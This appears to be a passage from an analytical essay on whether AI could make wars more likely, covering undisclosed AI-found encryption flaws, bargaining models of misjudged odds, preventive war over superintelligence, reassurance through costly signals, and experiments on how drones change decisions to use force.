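In late 2026 two American companies and the US government disclosed one such discovery but withheld its details. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found flaws in part of the internet's encryption while testing its unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they are as old as the encryption methods. The companies reported the flaws to the government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not have these flaws.

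The companies had been more open about less sensitive results. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The companies became secretive when their findings did affect systems in use, which is also when the findings would start to matter to a foreign military.

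A foreign intelligence service can still infer a good deal. The weaknesses probably lie in the older methods that the post-quantum standards replace. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA's guidance does not say that anyone has broken them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outsiders have tried to work out the details. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's list that the secret might be an attack by ordinary computers on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one of these curves was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use for attacks too slow to be practical.

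The announcement is unlikely to be a bluff, because both companies now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, also quotes a report that British officials had confirmed the existence of an undisclosed discovery.

Rivals can also infer that they might find the weaknesses themselves, since two companies found them independently. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that Chinese models had already helped researchers in Finland and China find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future advances in computing. Those flaws are different, but their discovery shows that the United States is not the only country whose AI models can help with this kind of search.

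The announcement helps rivals much less in estimating who would win a war. They do not know which methods are weak, how much computing an attack would need, or whether anyone has carried one out. If the attack is only theoretical, the balance of power has not changed, but if American agencies can use it to read a rival's military messages, they may know that rival's plans. Upgrading the encryption would protect future messages but not those already recorded. Rivals also cannot tell how long any advantage has lasted. Soghoian thinks that only people with access to classified information could say whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies found them. The US government likewise cannot be sure that Chinese or Russian agencies did not find them first.

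*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that seemingly mixed messages from government and industry left even cybersecurity specialists in the United States struggling to judge how serious the threat was. Foreign governments have to judge it from the same messages, which may become rarer. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI code-breaking research at the NSA's request, and that the agency was considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant findings (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post).

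Publicly announced models are an incomplete guide for the same reason. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China. The companies had disclosed both models, but the findings they announced in December came from models they had not released.

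The case is good evidence that AI can produce a possible military advantage whose size outsiders cannot measure. It does not show that any government has changed its estimate of how a war would go or its willingness to fight one. The announcement may have encouraged caution, because a general who reads it has reason to doubt the security of his own communications and therefore his chances of winning. If the companies and the government had said nothing, his communications would have been just as vulnerable, but he would have been more confident. The period between the discovery and the announcement was therefore riskier. It seems to have lasted at least several weeks, since one of Reuters' sources dated Anthropic's pause to October.

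### Doubt and misplaced confidence

Less accurate estimates rule out a deal only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances are together too high. Suppose that the two states are again evenly matched, that war costs each of them 15, and that the errors in their estimates are unrelated, with every error up to a certain size equally likely. The estimates then rule out a deal whenever the two sides together overestimate their chances by more than 30 points. The table gives the chance of this when both sides' estimates are centred on the truth, when both lean ten points towards pessimism, and when both lean ten points towards optimism.

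| Largest error around the average | Both lean towards pessimism | No lean | Both lean towards optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 20 points | 0 | 3% | 28% |
| 30 points | 1% | 12.5% | 35% |

The middle column supports Hendrycks and colleagues. Even if neither side is biased, larger errors make it more likely that both will be too hopeful at once. But a lean towards optimism raises the chance more. With errors of up to 20 points and no lean, the chance is 3%. Raising the limit to 30 points increases it to 12.5%, while adding a ten-point lean instead increases it to 28%. These figures are probably too high for real crises, because they assume that neither government reconsiders when its rival refuses to give way.

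Much therefore depends on whether leaders recognize their own uncertainty. In principle, a government that cannot tell whether its chance of winning is 40% or 60% should act as if it were 50%. In practice, leaders who distrust unknown odds may allow a margin for safety, which moves them towards the pessimistic column. Even without that margin, a challenger in the one-demand model asked for less when it was moderately unsure of its rival's strength. But if a state's systems are compromised without its knowledge, its leaders feel no doubt. They demand what they think their strength entitles them to, and a rival that knows better refuses.

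Some historical research also casts doubt on a simple link between uncertainty and war. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes a study that challenges the view that states of nearly equal power are more inclined to fight, because that view ignores other countries that might join in. Both sides are often unsure whether a third country will intervene, which gives both a reason to hesitate. Doubt about how AI would perform could have the same effect if neither side thought it had the better information.

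Evidence that AI had made governments less sure of the odds would not let anyone predict which crises would end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* points out that states that are truly uncertain must sometimes stay at peace, since otherwise they would know that war was coming.

The contrast between AI and weapons that outsiders can count is also less sharp than it sounds. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most Western analysts, like the Russian government, expected Russia to win because it had far greater resources. They could count its tanks and aircraft, but the quick victory did not come. Training, morale and logistics were hard to measure long before AI. AI may make estimates go out of date faster, since a state can update software across a whole force much faster than it can retrain an army.

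The effect on war will also depend on whether commanders trust AI systems too much or too little, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz has studied. A government that overrates an untested system belongs in the right-hand column of the table, and one that underrates it belongs in the left.

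## The case that an expected shift in power is the greater danger

A state that expects to grow weaker may attack because it cannot rely on its rival's promises. Better estimates of strength would not prevent a war caused by this commitment problem, which some writers on AI consider a greater danger than uncertainty about present strength.

### A two-year example

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1 a year for two years. A war in either year decides who holds the prize from then on, and each side loses 0.2 by fighting. Each year B proposes a division, and A accepts it or fights. A has a 70% chance of winning now, but next year B will have a new weapon that cuts A's chance to 30%. Both know all this.

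If A attacks now, it has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 1 a year for two years, and it loses 0.2 by fighting, so it can expect 1.2. If it waits, B can offer at most the whole prize in the first year, which is worth 1. In the second year A would have only a 30% chance of winning, so it could expect 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 from fighting, and B will offer 0.1. A therefore attacks, because peace would bring it at most 1.1.

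B can expect only 0.4 from this war. If B gave A the whole prize this year and 0.2 next year, A would do as well as by fighting, and B would keep 0.8. But A knows that B will need to offer only 0.1 once it has the weapon. B would willingly promise the other 0.1 now, but it would have no reason to hand it over next year, so the peace fails.

If the weapon cut A's chance of winning only to 60%, A could count on 0.4 in the second year. Peace could bring A 1.4, so B could offer it enough to prevent war. A would be indifferent between war and peace if its chance fell to 40%.

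The large shift may also be uncertain. If A's chance of winning will either fall to 30% or stay at 70%, A can expect 0.1 next year if it falls and 0.5 if it stays. Waiting is then worth up to 1.5 minus 0.4 times the probability of the shift, so A attacks only if that probability exceeds 75%.

This threshold drops steeply when the prize lasts longer. If it lasted ten years, A would attack at any chance above about 8%. A might even start a war that it expected to lose. With a 40% chance of winning now and a certain fall to 10% next year, war over the ten-year prize is worth 3.8 to A and peace at most 1.7. The theory therefore produces a war without certain victory even when both sides judge each other's strength correctly. At the original odds, losses from fighting would rule out an attack over the ten-year prize only if they exceeded six years' worth of it for each side.

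### When the weapon may or may not arrive

Governments seldom know when a rival will acquire a weapon. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models that uncertainty. In each round, two states bargain over benefits worth 1. Either can respond to an offer by starting a war. From then on, the winner gets all the benefits, and both sides bear a loss in every round. After each peaceful round, either state may, by chance, acquire a new military technology.

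The model has four balances of power, each expressed as state A's chance of winning: *p*<sub>00</sub> if neither state has the technology, *p*<sub>10</sub> if only A has it, *p*<sub>01</sub> if only B has it, and *p*<sub>11</sub> if both do. Each state's chance of acquiring the technology in a given round depends on whether its rival already has it. The chance is at least as high when the rival has it as when neither does, because a state that sees its rival succeed knows the technology works and can try to steal it.

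Suppose only A has the technology, and B has a chance λ of acquiring it in each round. A attacks if

[δλ ÷ (1 − δ)] × (*p*<sub>10</sub> − *p*<sub>11</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>) > 1 − *p*<sub>10</sub> + *c*<sub>A</sub>,

where *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of war per round and δ is the value of the next round compared with this one. The second factor on the left is the fall in A's odds minus both sides' costs of war. The right-hand side is the most that B can add in the current round to what A expects from fighting.

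Suppose δ is 0.9, war costs each side 0.1, and A has a 90% chance of winning while it alone has the weapon but a 50% chance once both do. A attacks if B's chance of getting the weapon is above about 11% per round. If A's odds would fall only to 70%, it never attacks, even if B is certain to get the weapon, because the drop is no larger than the combined costs of war. The fraction δ ÷ (1 − δ), which is 9 here, applies only if B keeps its gain in every later round. A would have less reason to attack if that gain soon disappeared.

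War can also break out before either state has the weapon. Bas and Coe give examples of every combination. The four below use the same δ and the same costs.

| A's chance of winning if neither, only A, only B or both have the weapon | Chance per round of getting it while neither has it (A, B) | Chance per round of catching up (A, B) | When war breaks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 75%, 25%, 50% | 10%, 10% | 25%, 25% | never |
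| 50%, 90%, 10%, 50% | 10%, 10% | 20%, 20% | once one side has it |
| 60%, 90%, 10%, 70% | 1%, 25% | 5%, 30% | only while neither has it |
| 60%, 85%, 15%, 50% | 10%, 20% | 25%, 30% | while neither has it, or once one side does |

In the third row, A expects B to get the weapon soon and its own chance of winning to fall from 60% to 10%, so it fights before that happens. If it didn't, there would be peace, because A would be too weak to gain from a war and B would have little reason to start one when A was unlikely to catch up. In the last row, the prospect of a later war gives a state more reason to fight now, since it loses less by doing so if it will probably have to fight anyway. Earlier models did not have this effect because every shift in them favoured the same side.

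In this version of the model, the states never fight once both have the weapon, because no further shift can happen. In an extension where new technologies keep arriving, even two states that both have the latest weapon may fight if one is unusually strong and expects its advantage to fade. Fewer balances of power are safe when the balance changes more often. The extension fits AI better than the single-weapon version does, because developers release new AI models all the time.

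Bas and Coe also argue that most new technologies have modest military effects, so states that cannot foresee the next one should expect only a small shift in power, which is not worth a war. The danger is greatest when states know which technology is coming and have seen its effects elsewhere.

### Why a rising state hides its progress

A state developing a weapon usually becomes more likely to succeed as its work proceeds. Bas and Coe show that a rival that already has the weapon may then put off war until success is close, and so risk attacking too late. Suppose A has the weapon and will attack only when B's chance of getting it in the coming year exceeds 75%. A knows only that B will succeed within four years, with each year equally likely. As long as B has not succeeded, its chance for the coming year rises from 25% to a third, then a half, then 100%. A therefore waits until the fourth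 year, by which time there is a 75% chance that B already has the weapon.

If A could watch B's laboratories, it would know when B was close to success and could strike just before. B therefore has good reason to hide its progress, and this secrecy makes war less likely. Openness about present strength helps two states agree on their odds in a war, but a worried rival can use information about a programme's progress to time an attack. Openness about progress helps only when the progress is slow, because inspectors can then confirm that the rival has no need to hurry.

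In the model, both sides know that B has a programme. Debs and Monteiro studied what happens when A cannot tell whether B has one. In the two-year example, suppose B must choose whether to build the weapon. If A can see the work, B will not start it, because A would attack and leave B with 0.4, while B can have 0.8 by not building. If A cannot see the work and trusts B, B can build the weapon in secret and collect 1.2, minus what it spends on the weapon. A knows that B is tempted and may attack on suspicion alone. If A attacks whenever it thinks the chance of a shift is just above 75%, almost a quarter of its attacks will be against a B that was not about to gain anything.

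Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the US government justified by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. They also found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming. AI research is at least as easy to hide as a weapons programme, and much of it looks the same whether its purpose is civilian or military. Secrecy about whether a programme exists can lead to an attack on a state that has none, unlike the secrecy Bas and Coe describe, which protects a state whose programme everyone knows about.

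### Muskets, the atomic monopoly and the Six-Day War

Bas and Coe apply their model to three cases, including the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European ships brought muskets to Maori tribes on the northern coast before other tribes could get them. The northern tribes began raiding the south. The wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the first tribes with muskets attacked because they expected traders to supply their rivals soon. But they also mention that muskets reduced the attackers' losses, and that potatoes, another European import, gave war parties food for longer raids. Making war easier and less deadly for attackers narrows the bargaining range by itself, so the tribes might have attacked even if they hadn't feared losing their advantage.

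In the second case, the United States considered a preventive war but did not fight it. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and senior officials considered attacking the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly. President Truman wrote a note to himself in 1946 about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin. Historians usually explain his restraint by the burden of such a war, for which the country was unprepared, or by moral objections. Bas and Coe add that American leaders thought they had time. The intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet test by 1953 and thought it unlikely even in 1951 or 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from its spies. The United States then rearmed in about two years, which suggests that it could have prepared for war earlier if it had seen the need. Bas and Coe admit that the evidence does not show whether the faulty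 forecast mattered or whether the burden of war alone would have prevented an attack.

The third case is the war of June 1967 between Israel and several Arab states. Neither Israel nor Egypt had a usable nuclear weapon, but Israel was much closer to one, which gave Egypt a reason to attack first. According to some recent histories, Israel read Egyptian troop movements as preparation for a strike on its nuclear reactor at Dimona and struck first to prevent it, though other historians dispute this. Even if this account is right, the model explains only Egypt's motive. Israel started the war although it expected to grow stronger, and the model by itself does not explain why such a state would attack.

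### Preventive war over AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state might become able to subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. Or it might gain a monopoly on power by finding every hidden submarine and missile launcher, or by building a defence that stopped every missile. Rivals that saw either coming might sabotage the project or attack its datacentres. As precedents, the paper cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American planning in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took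 place, so these precedents show that people take preventive attack seriously but not that governments carry it out.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* explains why AI might make the commitment problem unusually severe. Other countries can normally punish a state that breaks an agreement by cutting trade or military cooperation. They could do little to a state with a decisive strategic advantage, which would be too strong for anyone to constrain, so they would have little reason to trust its earlier promises. The essay estimates that a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more likely than not to gain such an advantage. A reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10%. In the two-year example, A would attack only if it put that chance above 75%, but with ten years at stake 8% is enough, so even the reader's figure does not rule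 out a preventive war.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman (2025), argues that the assumptions behind the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence also support a case against it. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If both are true, rivals would have reason to fight before they lost the race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides would prefer to hold back if each could trust the other to do so.

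*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), analyses three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash judge a preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, but they think a state would be more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This agrees with Bas and Coe's view that a state finds it easier to judge a weapon that already exists than one that might exist. A state defending a monopoly would probably be the stronger side, while a state trying to prevent one would be attacking the leader in the race and would have a worse chance of winning. A war to prevent a monopoly is therefore closer to the claim that AI leads states to fight without certain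 victory, but Burdette and Demelash consider it the less likely of the two.

Karl Mueller argues that a motive for war would lead to war only if deterrence also failed (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). He considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race, but thinks China might have no interest in it. Chinese leaders could let American companies develop AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. Attacking those companies would destroy what China hoped to copy.

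### Brief leads, sabotage and failed attacks

Even a temporary lead can cause a war if the leader could use it to settle the dispute for good, because the rival may be defeated before it catches up. Suppose A and B are evenly matched in a dispute over a prize worth 1 a year for ten years. Each side would lose 0.2 by fighting, and B's chance of winning will rise to 70% for the second year only. B would attack in that year, because war would be worth 6.1 to it and peace at most 5.2. A can foresee this, so it attacks in the first year, when war is worth 4.8 to it and waiting at most 3.5.

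Nuclear weapons make it much less plausible that a state would use a lead this way. James Fearon, whose account of the commitment problem underlies most of this work, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A state could not test a disarming first strike in advance, and its target could respond with decoys, random movements, submarines and communications isolated from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled in by ship. If Fearon is right, AI cannot produce a shift large enough to justify war between well-armed nuclear powers, though it could still do so between states without nuclear weapons. But Mueller thinks fear of a disarming strike could lead to an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

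Leaders could also underestimate the threat. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. This complacency would make preventive war less likely, but it would also lead governments to neglect other dangers of AI.

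A worried state also has options short of war. Mueller counts cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers among the possible means of preventive attack. In the two-year example, suppose A can secretly sabotage B's weapon at a cost of 0.05, with an even chance of success, and B neither retaliates nor withdraws its offer. The best A can get without war rises from 1.1 to 1.25, so A no longer prefers to fight. If the chance of success were only 25%, A could get only 1.15 without war and would still choose to fight.

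Hendrycks and colleagues believe that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the threat already restrains the great powers. By analogy with mutual assured destruction, they use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction for a condition in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to wreck the project. If they are right, preventive action would be common but would seldom amount to war. Bas and Coe left limited attacks out of their model because such attacks have the same cause as a preventive war, and a state chooses between the two by comparing the losses it would suffer and its chances of success in each. A state would therefore choose sabotage over war only while sabotage was likely enough to work. Mueller suggests that states could deter attacks by hiding and hardening their AI facilities, but in the example above, making sabotage less likely to succeed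 pushes A back towards war.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an attack could eliminate a rival's AI programme. This objection applies to war as well as sabotage, because the calculation above assumes that A keeps the prize if it wins. If B could rebuild its programme elsewhere after losing, A would suffer the losses of war and face the same threat again a few years later. A rational state has less reason to launch an attack that might fail, but it may still try if failure would do it little harm.

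### How a stronger state could reassure its rivals

If broken promises are the problem, countries need a way to make promises that others can believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It identifies two main obstacles. Incentives that restrain a country today may have little effect once it is far stronger, and its intentions may change if its leaders or their ambitions change. Even a sincere promise is therefore weak evidence of how the country would behave later.

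Patell and Guest examine four kinds of costly signal, in which a state accepts some cost to make its promise more believable.

| Signal | When the state bears the cost | Example | Patell and Guest's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to respect sovereignty | Probably too weak alone |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building a base to defend an ally | Poorly suited to showing restraint |
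| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | Fail for the same reason |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Assets held by a third party | Among the more promising, but untried |

The two base examples come from research on how states show that they will fight, but showing that they will not is harder. Suppose the leading state would lose 20 in a preventive war, and dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 to convince its rivals and avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because it would avoid the war and dominate them later. The aggressive government would make any sacrifice that the restrained one would, so rivals learn nothing from it.

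A penalty for breaking the promise works differently because it never applies to a restrained government. In this example it would have to be at least 100 to stop an aggressive government. Patell and Guest doubt that the damage to the country's reputation would be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have few ways to punish a country that already dominated them. They suggest giving Congress more control over the use of force, which would increase the political penalty for an attack. But presidents have often found ways around Congress, and the Trump administration said it did not need approval for its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme.

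Reducible costs do not rely on anyone's disapproval. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But a deposit of chips that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. The United States might also be strong enough by then to take the chips back by force, although the host could destroy them as soon as an attack began.

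Patell and Guest also consider making it impossible to use AI to subjugate another country, by building systems that cannot help or that refuse to. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to verify that no secret unrestricted systems existed, and that the restricted ones would not help build unrestricted successors. Weapons that worked only in response to an attack would raise similar difficulties, because each side would have an incentive to deceive the mechanism that detects attacks.

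Other proposals rely less on promises. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines mutual restraint and assurance with resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States, whether or not it leads the race, to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. A country confident that it could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to start a war to prevent it.

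The measures that Patell and Guest examine would not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it aggressively, unless perhaps several were combined with major technical advances. But a rival unsure of either point needs only enough reassurance to keep its fear below the level at which it would attack. In the two-year example, lowering A's estimate of the danger from 80% to 70% would prevent the war. In the ten-year example, the estimate would have to fall below about 8%, so modest reassurance is likely to work only on rivals that expect any American advantage to be short-lived or too limited to decide a war.

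## The case that AI makes a failed attack cheaper

AI could also lead states to fight without changing anyone's estimate of the odds. A government weighs its chance of winning against what it would lose by trying, and if machines do the fighting, it may lose little. Suppose a state could win a prize worth 100 by attacking and would get nothing by staying at home. If attacking brings losses of 50 whatever the result, the state gains on average only when its chance of success is above 50%. If the losses are 10, the chance only has to be above 10%. These break-even odds equal the losses from attacking divided by the value of the prize.

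A state that attacks at worse odds will fail more often. Suppose that its opportunities range evenly from hopeless to certain, and that it attacks whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost. If victory is worth 100 and an attack costs 50 whether or not it succeeds, the state attacks in half of the cases and wins 75% of the time. If the cost falls to 10, it attacks in 90% of the cases and wins only 55% of the time. This is the most direct route from AI to wars without certain victory, because it doesn't require the attacker to misjudge its chances.

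The calculation leaves out the target's option of making a deal. At a 30% chance of winning, an attack that costs 50 is worth −20, so the threat isn't credible. If the cost falls to 10, the attack is worth 20, and the target has a reason to concede about that much to avoid a war. A lower cost also narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, so a smaller disagreement about the odds is enough to prevent a settlement. But without private information or some other obstacle, the two sides would still settle.

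The one-demand model shows the combined effect of cheaper attacks and private information. As before, war costs the defender 15 on average, and the challenger knows only that the actual cost is within *s* of 15.

| *s* | Chance of war if fighting costs the challenger 15 | If it costs 5 | If it costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 12.5% | 33% | 44% |
| 15 | 25% | 42% | 50% |

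In the last row, cutting the challenger's cost from 15 to zero doubles the chance of war, because the challenger demands more when a refusal hurts it less. In the first row, the same cut makes no difference, because the challenger knows enough to choose a demand that the defender is sure to accept.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside expect AI to make the outcome of wars harder to judge. They also argue that autonomous weapons would weaken domestic resistance to war. Public support for a war tends to fall as casualties rise, and a government that sent machines would lose fewer soldiers. Remotely piloted drones already offer this advantage, but they need human operators and an enemy can jam them. AI adds to the older argument about drones because weapons that find and attack targets on their own could overcome both limits.

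The United Nations' disarmament research institute similarly argues that armed drones may make it politically easier for a state to use force, by giving it the impression of lower risk (UNIDIR, 2023). That impression could lead to an attack even if it is wrong.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) give the fullest version of the argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They assume, optimistically in their view, that autonomous weapons will comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional warfare does. Their argument therefore does not depend on the weapons being indiscriminate or unreliable, and they expect the danger to grow as the weapons improve. The argument does not depend on superhuman AI either, but it does require machines to replace soldiers instead of fighting beside them.

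The effect depends on the opponent. Against a much weaker country, an army of machines would reduce the political backlash at home against a war of aggression. Between rivals of similar strength, it would make small clashes easier to start, and one of them might grow into a larger war.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want armies to keep a meaningful number of soldiers on the battlefield alongside their machines. Under their proposal, manufacturers would not design weapons to operate where no friendly humans are present, and armies would not field all-machine formations. But the proposal asks governments to endanger soldiers they could have spared, partly so that those governments still have something to lose by going to war. A government planning a war of aggression would have the least reason to agree.

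### More frequent and less decisive wars

The political scientist Erik Gartzke doubts that losses would stay low in a war between machines. In *Blood and robots* (2019), he predicts that automation will make conflict more frequent but less decisive. In the bargaining model, fighting can end a dispute by showing both sides what further fighting would bring. A battle between machines reveals which side has the better machines, but little about how much either side would suffer to get its way. A state that sends only robots might care a great deal about the outcome or hardly at all, so its opponent has a reason to hold out. The loser can also build more robots, so a victory may not last unless the winner destroys the loser's factories.

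Gartzke expects civilians to suffer for a related reason. A side that wants to force its enemy to give way has to hurt it. In Somalia, the warlord Muhamed Farrah Aidid persuaded President Clinton to withdraw American forces from Mogadishu by killing 18 Americans. Destroying machines built to spare soldiers may not hurt the enemy enough, and if there are no soldiers within reach, the weaker side must either concede or attack people elsewhere. In the Second World War, Britain and the United States invested in bombers partly to avoid the heavy casualties of trench warfare. Their crews could rarely hit military targets, and the two countries ended up bombing cities.

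If Gartzke is right, attacking with machines reduces the attacker's losses only at first. A government that foresaw years of terrorism against its citizens would take that harm into account and require better odds before attacking. The danger comes from governments that consider only the soldiers' lives they would save, and so attack at worse odds.

The evidence from Pakistan, the site of the longest drone campaign, is mixed. Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, found that strikes that killed militants led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities, without reducing attacks on government targets. The strikes drove militants into cities, where they faced unfamiliar terrain and a stronger government presence, and so turned to attacking civilians. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* links the American drone programme to 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month, from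 about 21, and 51 to 86 fewer casualties, from about 100, in the area the programme covered. Both findings can be right if the drones suppressed violence in one place and moved some of it to another. They support Gartzke's prediction about civilians better than his explanation, since the militants went to the cities to escape the drones, not to hurt Americans.

### Experiments on starting an attack

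If attacks become more likely when failure does the attacker less harm, people should approve a drone mission that they would reject for soldiers at the same odds. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) tested this with a scenario in which the United States planned to destroy a facility where a hostile state was developing chemical weapons. In the first experiment, 78 American officers and 303 members of the public read that the mission had a moderate chance of success and decided whether to launch it. In the second, 1,609 other members of the public read that the chance was either low or high and rated the plan.

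| Who supported the mission | Ground troops | Crewed bomber | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, moderate chance of success | 8% | 31% | 63% |
| Public, moderate chance | 61% | 52% | 57% |
| Public, low chance | 16% | 20% | 40% |
| Public, high chance | 53% | 61% | 77% |

The officers' answers match the theory's prediction, although each group had only about 26 officers. The differences in the second row are small enough to be due to chance. In the larger public sample, replacing troops with drones raised approval by about 24 percentage points, whether the odds of success were low or high. But raising the odds from low to high added about 37 points for either kind of force. More people approved of sending soldiers on a mission likely to succeed than of sending drones on one likely to fail.

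More than a third of the officers would not launch even the drone mission. Some worried about what the enemy would do after a failed attack, and one pointed out that failure could provoke the use of chemical weapons that the mission was meant to prevent.

Other research casts doubt on how much the weapon itself matters. A 2015 survey experiment with about 2,000 Americans, summarized by Political Violence at a Glance, found that people preferred uncrewed air strikes to crewed ones except when civilians were at risk. But McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspect that such experiments exaggerate the effect. Leaders may choose drones where ground troops would be in particular danger, so people who read about a drone strike may imagine a different conflict than those who read about a raid. When McDonald and Walsh told participants in three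 experiments that the weather had determined whether drones or troops were used, support was no higher for drones. Lin-Greenberg's participants knew the odds of success, which removes some, but not all, of this guesswork.

### What happens after a drone is lost

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, used wargames to test whether the lack of a pilot explains this kind of difference. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had half an hour to plan the American response after a fictional country shot down a reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a Predator drone, and three had lost an aircraft and its crew of four.

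None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew would have been 1 in 35. The teams that lost a drone mostly chose diplomatic protests and shows of force. One officer's team agreed that it was "not going to war over a Predator". The teams that lost a crew talked more about retaliation, and two of them planned to send forces into enemy territory to recover the bodies.

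In a survey, 158 officers also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. The price of the machine seems to matter less than whether anyone was inside. When Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

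This restraint has a drawback, because a rival that expects no retaliation has less reason to hold its fire. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft. He also expects a state to stop holding back if repeated losses seriously weaken its forces. All the players in the main wargames had American military backgrounds, and they faced no opposing team that could respond to their choices.

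### Why the savings may be smaller than they look

These experiments study the side that lost a machine. A drone strike that kills people gives the target the same reason to retaliate as any other strike. In the break-even example, suppose the attack still costs 10, but a failed attack also provokes retaliation that costs the attacker 60. The attacker now needs an almost 44% chance of success to break even, instead of 10%. Avoiding the loss of soldiers therefore matters most against targets that cannot retaliate, and much less between well-armed states.

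In the one-demand model, the chance of war depends on the two sides' combined costs. Suppose autonomous weapons cut the challenger's cost from 15 to zero but raise the defender's average cost from 15 to 30. With *s* at 15, the chance of war stays at 25%. The challenger demands more, but the defender concedes more often than it would if only the challenger's cost had fallen. The risk of war rises only if the weapons lower the challenger's cost by more than they raise the defender's.

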